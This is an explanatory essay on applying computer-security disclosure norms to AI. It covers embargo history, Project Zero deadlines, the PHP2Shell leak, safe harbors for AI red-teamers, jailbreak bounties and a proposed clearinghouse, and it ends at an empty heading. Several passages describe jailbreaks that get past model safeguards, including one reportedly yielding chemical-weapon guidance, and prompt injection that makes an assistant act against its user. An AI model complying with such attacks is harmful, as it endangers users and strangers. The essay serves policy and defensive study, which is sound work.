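# Security researchers on applying vulnerability-disclosure norms to AI

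## How computer security settled its disclosure norms

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting weaknesses in computer systems to the people who can fix them and, eventually, to the public. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading private data or knocking a service offline. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. Since the late 1980s, security researchers and software companies have developed norms for both decisions.

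AI developers now face a version of the same problem. Outsiders find inputs that get a model past its safeguards ("jailbreaks") and other ways to make AI systems misbehave. Some security researchers want to extend the existing disclosure customs to these findings. Others think AI needs new definitions and public records before that can work, and still others doubt that much of AI fits the customs at all. AI models have also become very good at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and in 2026 that reopened an argument about disclosure that the field had largely settled.

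### Secrecy and its critics

In the early years of networked computing, a person who found a bug told the vendor privately and waited for a fix. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). Its staff checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed.

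The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in the monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that because CERT would not publish a bug without a fix, a vendor could keep it secret by not fixing it, and many bugs stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. In a 2007 essay, Schneier argued that a vulnerability hurts users far more than it hurts the company that sold them the software, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough.

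Researchers first announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and vendors called such flaws theoretical. Researchers then turned to full disclosure, publishing the complete details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix existed. Many did this on a mailing list named Bugtraq. The computer press reported on the posts, and vendors rushed to patch the flaws.

Schneier's "window of exposure" helps explain what the two camps disagreed about. It graphs the danger from a single flaw over time. Danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls once a patch comes out, though never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. Both camps wanted to reduce the total danger over time. Defenders of secrecy hoped to keep the danger low by limiting who knew about the flaw, while defenders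 of full disclosure hoped to shorten the period of danger by forcing a quick fix.

The best-known attack on full disclosure is *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), written by the manager of Microsoft's security response centre after a year in which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage. Each of the five worms Culp listed exploited a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and even the file names. Culp also disputed the claim that publicity makes people protect themselves. Vendors had released patches for these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few users had installed them. Culp added that an administrator needs the patch but does not need to know how to exploit the flaw.

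Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Culp's evidence that published exploits helped the worm writers is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't address Schneier's main claim, which was about vendors. Without the threat of publicity, they might not have released those patches a year early, or at all.

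The two men also disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier favoured telling the vendor first, setting a publication date a few weeks away and sticking to it, and he thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. CERT by then allowed vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing a 30-day secrecy period. The remaining dispute was over who controlled the timing and what to do when a flaw affected many vendors at once. In October 2001 a Finnish university group found flaws affecting SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and chose not to publish because the problem was so large. CERT coordinated the response and, as Schneier reported the following year, blamed the long delay on the number of vendors involved.

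Under the compromise, once called "responsible disclosure" and now usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Schneier accepted it in 2007 on the condition that the threat of publication remained real, arguing that such a threat works almost as well as publication.

### One report, day by day

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, made the threat of publication routine. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), so the team adopted a fixed limit of 90 days. It enforced the limit strictly, causing a row with Microsoft when Google reportedly refused the company's request for two more days. Google later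 added a 14-day extension for vendors with a patch already scheduled, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*.

From 2021 until late 2026, the team followed a "90+30" rule. Suppose one of its researchers finds a flaw in a company's web server. On day 0, the researcher sends the company a detailed technical description and states the deadline. This begins the embargo, the agreed period during which the flaw's details are kept from the public. Under a trial that started in 2025, the public learns within a week that a report exists and when its deadline falls, but gets no technical detail. Meanwhile, the vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. In one example in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the patch ships on day 47 and the full report becomes public on day 77, after users have had 30 days to install the patch.

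A vendor can't delay disclosure by staying silent. The finder can bring in an outside coordinator such as CERT, and Project Zero publishes the details on day 90 even if no patch is available. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for the grace period, which moves publication to day 120. If the vendor declines to fix the bug, the team makes the report public and marks the bug as one the vendor won't fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. By mid-2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which took 216 days.

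Project Zero's records offer some evidence that deadlines make vendors patch faster. It had handled 1,927 issues since introducing the 14-day grace period in February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, while the other 60 went public unpatched. Over seven years, one vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40%, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

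Those figures fit the theory, but they come from one team's own caseload and aren't compared with similar bugs reported without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. Some of the gain may therefore have come from vendors taking longer to fix other people's bugs.

The team answered Culp's worry about arming attackers by saying that it usually publishes only one part of the exploit chain an attacker needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found a different bug anyway. This was reasonable as long as turning a bug report into a working attack took rare skill and a lot of effort.

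### What AI does to a 90-day embargo

A long embargo makes sense if fixes take time and nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. The second condition was always doubtful. Schneier pointed out in 2001 that attackers sometimes know of a flaw months or years before the vendor does, and Project Zero gave the same reason for setting deadlines.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses AI to look for bugs in other people's software, and until now it has given vendors 90 days before disclosing them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027. The company argues that models can now help write fixes, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone running another. It reports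 seeing more rediscovery as capabilities rise, though it gives no rate. It will also contact an outside coordinator if a vendor doesn't respond within 15 days, instead of 30. It keeps the seven-day limit for flaws under attack, and will negotiate a timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

Project Zero reached a similar view in the same week. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, called the timeline the team's policy had encouraged "clearly insufficient". Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported that the team's disclosure window will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Both organisations will end up with a shorter limit for serious bugs than the 45 days CERT allowed in 2001.

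Anthropic and Silvanovich differ about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will still hold back full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. Silvanovich argues that such a delay is no longer meaningful, because attackers can use language models to work out the bug from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. If that is right, the most important period is between a patch's release and its installation, which is also when the worms Culp wrote about did their damage.

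Shorter disclosure windows put more pressure on the people who write the fixes, who in open-source projects are often small groups of maintainers. Maintainers had been arguing about this since spring. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a bug that AI had found, and to stop working on such bugs in secret. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depends on how much the discovery cost, and distinguished a bug that a small open model finds on a desktop computer from one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. Dahlman mainly argued that AI speeds up finding bugs more than fixing them, and that dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers more often without producing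 more patches. Walton (2026), also in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought that letting AI sort incoming reports could give maintainers some relief, as long as the project has thorough tests to catch the AI's mistakes.

Dahlman's asymmetry looks real. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic disclosed that some serious bugs it had reported were past its existing 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic promises to include a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible and to agree on a pace before sending any one project a large batch. Someone who knows the code still has to check each patch and get it to users. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) of Red Hat, a large distributor of open-source software, defended a process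 driven by people and trust, which Fox thinks the speed of AI cannot override.

### The PHP leak

That process had just gone badly for a bug in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model in an OpenAI programme, found a way to take over PHP servers without logging in. Another security firm, Wiz, and OpenAI itself each found the bug independently in the following weeks, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Calif and OpenAI were using related tools, so Wiz's discovery is better evidence than OpenAI's that such bugs no longer stay private for long.

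The episode also involved an older kind of failure. Whittaker (2026) explained in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The vendors Schneier described had similarly called vulnerabilities "theoretical". Calif later built working exploits for the PHP bugs with AI's help.

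The worse of the two flaws took weeks to fix. When a request ran out of memory, PHP immediately stopped what it was doing, and an attacker who timed this could exploit the half-built data left behind. The fix changed 390 files. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the team opened its advisory on August 27, began reviewing a fix on September 25 and finished it on October 18. The participants planned to publish on October 22.

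On the Tuesday, rumours and the flaws' CVE numbers (their identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) began circulating online. Calif accidentally posted a video of the exploit. The security firm watchTowr confirmed publicly that the bugs were real, and PHP's maintainers moved the release to Wednesday. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it more than six hours before the official release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it.

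Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempted attacks to October 17, before any public leak. If that date is right, secrecy was no longer protecting users even before the maintainers had finished the patch.

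The leak brought the release forward by only a day, so it is hard to say how much harm it did by itself. Governments took websites offline, including more than 30 British services, though some of that would have happened on any schedule. One clear harm was bad advice. The setting people most often recommended online applied to the other of the two flaws, and Daubois found that none of the write-ups included the stopgap that PHP's own advisory put first. Defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking, but by mid-November attackers were using the flaw against unpatched Check Point network gateways, in some cases to destroy data (Jones, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*).

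Project Zero had long refused by default to share its reports with third parties, because wider sharing leads to more leaks and slower patches. That policy is hard to follow for a flaw in PHP, since hosting companies and distributors need time to prepare. After the episode, OpenAI proposed sharing reports more widely in stages and letting the maintainers decide who hears first, as summarised in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). OpenAI left the length of the window open and asked maintainers and researchers for their views.

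The PHP dates show why that is difficult. A strict 30-day limit, counted from the advisory, would have expired on September 26, one day after the maintainers began reviewing a fix that took them three more weeks to finish.

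## The case for extending the norms and protecting AI testers

Anyone can download PHP and run it on their own machine, so Calif did not need permission to attack it. But the most capable AI models run on servers their makers control. An outsider needs an account to test one, and the company can close that account, so researchers can lose access for finding the kind of flaw that a disclosure policy is meant to uncover.

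In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer these testers a safe harbor. In software security, a safe harbor is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who look for flaws in good faith and follow set conditions. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

### Why outsiders hold back

The paper compared seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Nearly all of them banned jailbreaking in their terms of service. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to show that it will write hate speech therefore breaks the same rule as a user who wants the hate speech. The company can close either account, and the paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven. Cohere, by contrast, allowed adversarial testing as long as the tester immediately reported any prohibited output.

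Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen's accounts and added a threat of legal action to its terms.

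A ban can also end other projects that rely on the same account, which makes researchers cautious. In informal discussions, the authors and their colleagues described researchers who studied milder attacks than they otherwise might have, or shared their results only with people they knew. The authors acknowledge that these discussions left out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. The discussions make the deterrent effect plausible but can't show how much research it prevented.

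Some companies run access programmes for researchers, which the authors considered a poor substitute. The company picks who gets in, and some applicants never hear that they have been turned down. Researchers strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Several companies also had safe harbors already, but these covered only conventional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Much of the outside testing went instead to Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can run it on their own computers, without an account that a company could close.

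### Two promises and what they cost

The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue. Under the authors' model wording, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It would make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It would waive any conflicting terms of service, for the research only, and if somebody else sued, it would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. A company can't waive criminal law, so the authors asked governments for separate guidance on tests that might produce illegal material. They cared most that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith.

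None of this helps a researcher whose account the company has closed. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts for good-faith research, and would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer an access programme with independent review, hear appeals and restore wrongly closed accounts.

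In return, researchers would take on much the same duties as people who test ordinary software. They would stay within the systems open to testing, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or look for other people's data, and if they came across any, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. But the scope is much wider than in software security, because it includes any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids.

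OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. The authors thought the new wording still left some doubt about what it covered.

### Could a misuser pose as a researcher?

Someone who wants help making a weapon has an incentive to claim to be testing the model. Longpre and colleagues answered that people would be judged afterwards on what they did, not on what they called themselves, and would lose protection if they broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules.

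They sketched a more detailed procedure for accounts. A researcher registers in advance by submitting a form with their name, institution, the sensitive topics they will study and a timetable. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff look for a matching form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check that the institution is recognised, that the forbidden requests fit the declared topics, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. Staff who still have doubts can suspend the account and contact the institution, and the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Universities and nonprofits could also vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

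Judging people afterwards works well for lawsuits, since a court can look at the whole record. It works less well for access, because suspending an impostor doesn't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given them. The promise covers penalties against accounts and doesn't require companies to turn off their safeguards, so an impostor would mainly gain more attempts before a ban. That may be tolerable for hate speech, but it is harder to accept for weapons, where one successful attempt could be enough.

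Registration reduces this risk by restoring some of the gatekeeping that the authors wanted to remove. Southen, whom the paper lists without an institution, would seem to fail the first check. The authors conceded that their proposal needed to engage more fully with counterarguments, and that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse needed measuring.

### From protection to reporting

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors, addressed what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel summarised the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They wrote that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer when others are also affected.

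The group designed a standard flaw report. In it, the researcher identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. For bad outputs, the group also wants figures on how often they appear. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence.

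The paper also supplied legal language for companies to adopt. A company would take legal action only if there was evidence that the researcher had broken its rules, rather than at its "sole discretion". It also recommended "flaw bounties", which would extend bug bounties, the programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, to safety and trustworthiness problems. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw, which is difficult when the company provides only an email address.

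The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports of flaws and pass them to the developers, data suppliers and others affected, much as CERT did with the SNMP flaws. A researcher can't be expected to know everyone who needs a warning, because a flaw in one model is often present in others, and companies don't always tell the public when they build models into products.

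### What the law has and hasn't changed

Researchers had meanwhile asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201 for testing the trustworthiness of AI, but they did not get one. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing the request because the law probably didn't apply to such testing anyway. A jailbreak prompt doesn't break a lock, because it goes through the system like any other prompt, and neither does opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban.

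The Register also found the evidence unpersuasive. Longpre and colleagues had given no specific example of research that section 1201 had deterred, and Southen had finished the project by opening two more accounts. The Register concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over closed systems, whether or not the law applied. An exemption might even have implied that ordinary testing was illegal.

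In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption, and Tanvi Chopra welcomed the Office's reasoning. They said a researcher threatened under section 1201 could now point to the ruling. But they stressed that the ruling only clarified the law and did not grant an exemption, and that other techniques, and other laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still carried some risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, had supported an exemption and thought section 1201 might cover at least one kind of jailbreak, in which a model is made to reveal its hidden instructions.

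The ruling somewhat weakens the argument for a legal safe harbor, at least with respect to copyright law. It makes a technical safe harbor look more important, because the Register identified the power to close accounts as the real obstacle, and no copyright exemption would limit that power.

Security researchers have slightly more protection from criminal prosecution than other testers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

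In January, HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap with a standard AI safe harbor that its customers can adopt. An adopting company promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections, and grants them limited exemptions from its terms. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines research to include looking for an "unintended outcome", so it covers more than conventional security. The definition excludes people who withhold their findings until someone pays. HackerOne's safe harbor is close to the legal safe harbor of 2024. It includes no appeals process and no promise to restore suspended accounts, and it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

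State legislators have so far left AI companies to decide how to treat security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten frontier AI bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August. The bills put duties on large developers and create no offence for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security work that uses a frontier model. The people who do this work are a different group from those who test the models themselves. Disclose.io, which campaigns on security research, worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though it presents this as an inference. It prefers Connecticut's law, which excludes authorised tests by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access.

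The European Union has put more weight on evaluation that companies arrange. Its code of practice requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to seek independent external evaluation in most cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This duty does not itself protect people who test models without an invitation.

### Silence as the price of reporting

In August 2026, two experienced testers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even researchers willing to follow every rule often had nowhere to report a jailbreak. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Research by one of the two had found tens to hundreds of these in two out of four frontier models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers including OpenAI, and reported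 that even with those contacts, companies disputed the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may encourage such silence, because a written record of a danger could help someone suing the company, but an overloaded inbox would explain xAI's silence just as well.

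OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms covered all prompts, findings and communications. It was unclear whether a participant could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

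Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date, which removes the pressure that Project Zero's deadlines put on vendors. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the researcher might not get paid.

Companies have good reason to keep a jailbreak's prompts and outputs secret. A working jailbreak for weapons questions could do harm if it got out before a fix, and parts of it might remain dangerous afterwards. But that doesn't justify stopping a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that a serious jailbreak existed and how long the company took to deal with it.

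Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. It opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model, and anyone could take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants could publish once they had coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and could report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The channel paid nothing and covered only one kind of harm.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often against criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises its strong safeguards has an interest in rating findings as less severe. When Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, it acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

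### Publishing anyway

Many jailbreakers skip the bounties and post their findings on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Some want attention or revenge, and others want to force a quick fix. Those who want a quick fix can cite Schneier's argument about publicity. A vendor that has ignored a report for months has little reason to complain if the finder publishes. Under Project Zero's rules, the details of xAI's flaw would have become public after 90 days.

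How well the argument applies to AI depends on who is in danger. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in an email or web page make an AI assistant act against its user. Publishing the flaw helps that user, who can then disconnect the assistant from their mailbox. The potential victims of a weapons jailbreak are strangers who may never have used the product and can do nothing to protect themselves. Full disclosure is much harder to defend in that case, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose it for powerful jailbreaks even though they think the existing channels are inadequate.

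A researcher could announce that such a jailbreak exists and keep the method private. This approach failed with software vendors before Bugtraq, but it would work better if an independent party could confirm the claim.

### The clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to take reports all year, verify who submitted them and grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with help from specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from developers' contributions and release figures on how common jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix. They model the body on CERT and count FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 that sends reports into CERT's process, as an early step. Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026)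 made a similar point in May, describing universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

In the meantime, they asked developers to publish their grading criteria and narrow their non-disclosure agreements. Researchers should be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to alert governments and other affected companies straight away.

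A clearinghouse would address the main weakness of a private bounty, which is that one company receives the report, judges it and decides whether anyone else will hear of it. But developers would help fund the clearinghouse and write its grading standard, so it would need some protection from their influence. Telling many companies and governments at once also creates more chances for a leak. PHP's maintainers had trouble with leaks in a much smaller group, and a leaked universal jailbreak could work on several companies' models.

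Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute supported outside reporting more cautiously in September 2025, in a joint post on the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* page. They thought public reporting programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

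They advised developers to define what counts as a success, review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders in. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, relayed the warning that without mature security management, reported bypasses might not be handled properly. xAI's automated reply suggests what poor handling can look like. A clearinghouse could make sure that such a report reached the right people and that others knew about it, but the developer would still need staff who could reproduce and fix the jailbreak.

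The agencies also left open how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. A bypass that makes a shopping assistant give rude answers may be trivial there but serious in a product that can send payments. Any common grading standard would have to specify which use a grade applies to.

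## The case for new definitions and records for AI flaws

People have to agree that something is an AI flaw before anyone can grade it. In two cases from 2023, lawyers filed court briefs citing judgments that chatbots had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, even though nobody had attacked the chatbots. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) asked whether such errors are just part of a system's known failure rate or a deeper problem that its maker should investigate and disclose.

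Software security customs can't settle that, because they start from a vulnerability and there may not be one here. Some security researchers therefore want to keep the coordinated disclosure process but change what people can report through it.

### What CVE's definition leaves out

The nonprofit MITRE runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue that numbered the PHP flaws. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) cite its familiar definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

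Many AI problems fit existing definitions of a vulnerability. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward private messages breaches confidentiality, even if the attacker wrote it in English instead of code. LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models, already has CVE entries.

The usual definition of a vulnerability does not cover a hiring model that ranks one ethnic group below another, or a chatbot that gives confident but wrong legal advice. Neither case involves an attacker, an outage or a leak. Stretching "integrity" to cover wrong answers would make every mistake a vulnerability, and these models make mistakes often.

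Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" to mean unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the model's designers. Later work on reporting uses a wider definition, which extends CERT's definition of a vulnerability (a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy) to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. The choice matters most when a developer has promised very little. A model released without a description would have hardly any flaws under the narrower definition. The wider one lets a tester appeal to an implied policy, but somebody then has to decide what the developer implied.

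### Giving machine-learning flaws CVE numbers

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and two colleagues (2020) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT, considered as a thought experiment what would happen if the existing vulnerability catalogue included machine learning. They chose CVE numbers because so much security work depends on them. Scanning tools identify the software on a machine and look up the matching numbers, and US civilian agencies must patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice means those with a number. If a flaw has no number, the people who run the affected systems may never hear of it, even if it is famous among academics.

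CVE's rules are looser than its definition of a vulnerability. Anything a product's owner considers a vulnerability counts as one, and the organisations that issue CVE numbers may accept any report of a new vulnerability with a negative impact. Spring and colleagues concluded that the written rules would not have to change to admit flaws in machine-learning algorithms.

The harder problem was deciding whether a CVE number should go to the algorithm, which is the mathematical procedure that trains a model, or to the model object, which is the trained result. CERT had published a note, without a CVE number, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, misclassify inputs more or less at will. There was precedent for numbering the method, since a flaw in a shared communications protocol gets a single number that covers every product using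 it. But a protocol has a designer or standards body that can repair it, whereas nobody owns gradient descent, and researchers had quickly broken most of the proposed defences. Assigning a number would have alerted almost everyone who used machine learning to a flaw that had no patch.

A trained model is more clearly a product, with an owner who can be told about the flaw, but the early cases were still handled differently. MITRE issued a CVE number for a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that let outsiders build a copy of its model from the scores it returned. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note, but the flaw got no CVE number. Cattell and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that the existing system has little precedent for judging such flaws.

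A CVE entry usually lists the affected versions so that users can check whether they have one, but users of a hosted chatbot often can't see which version they are using. Once the company changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw. These problems aren't unique to AI, since CVE entries are rare for online services of any kind. CERT similarly reports in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that many difficulties it first listed for internet-connected devices also apply to AI.

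Spring and colleagues left fairness out of their study because designers don't usually treat it as a security question. So even a successful extension of CVE along these lines would have covered attacks on a hiring model but not the model's bias.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, step by step

Cattell and colleagues wanted a process that could handle both. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the vendor first publishes an extended model card. A standard model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The extended version covers the whole system, including any filters around the model, and states the system's intent and scope. The intent is a mission statement backed by measurable claims. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might claim that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. The scope section lists known problems that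 the vendor doesn't expect to fix within a year.

A tester who finds a violation sends the vendor the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they contradict the card. Software should be able to rerun the inputs and confirm the behaviour. The vendor checks whether the data support the claim and whether the behaviour breaks a promise on the card. It can accept the report, ask for more data, or reject it as out of scope or statistically unsound.

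If the vendor rejects a report, the tester can appeal to an independent panel. The panel may examine confidential data that the vendor wouldn't show the tester, which helps when the vendor argues that a fairer sample would reveal no problem. If the report stands, its examples are added to the vendor's own tests, and the system reruns them periodically because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

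The scope can also grow. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose chatbot in advance, so the vendor would regularly review how people use it. If enough people started asking it for tax advice, for example, the card would have to cover that use, and testers could then report failures in it.

The process depends heavily on a document that the vendor writes. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive model card for Meta's Llama 2 with one from the French company Mistral that is too sparse to support such a process. A vendor that promises more gives testers more to report, so the process could reward vague cards. The rule about common uses would limit this, but the paper leaves the threshold blank, and each company would, at least at first, identify the common uses of its own models.

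### Why one bad output proves little

Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one miss is of little use. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get spam through reliably.

For most claims on a model card, showing a violation takes statistics. Suppose a card states that a filter lets through 3% of harmful requests. A tester draws 100 requests at random from an agreed set, and five get through. This doesn't establish a violation, because the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from roughly 2% to 11%. A filter with a true rate of exactly 3% would let five or more requests through in about 18% of such tests. If 50 out of 1,000 got through, the interval would narrow to about 3.8% to 6.5%, and the vendor would struggle to defend its figure.

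A single bad output is much weaker evidence. One failure in one attempt is consistent with any true failure rate from about 2.5% to 100%. If the tester tried 200 prompts and reported only the one that produced a failure, even that range is meaningless.

Cattell and colleagues recognize that some outputs are unacceptable even once. If a model gives out working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer needs to act before anyone estimates a failure rate. The statistical standard suits claims about bias and reliability better than it suits the worst jailbreaks.

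### The DEF CON trial

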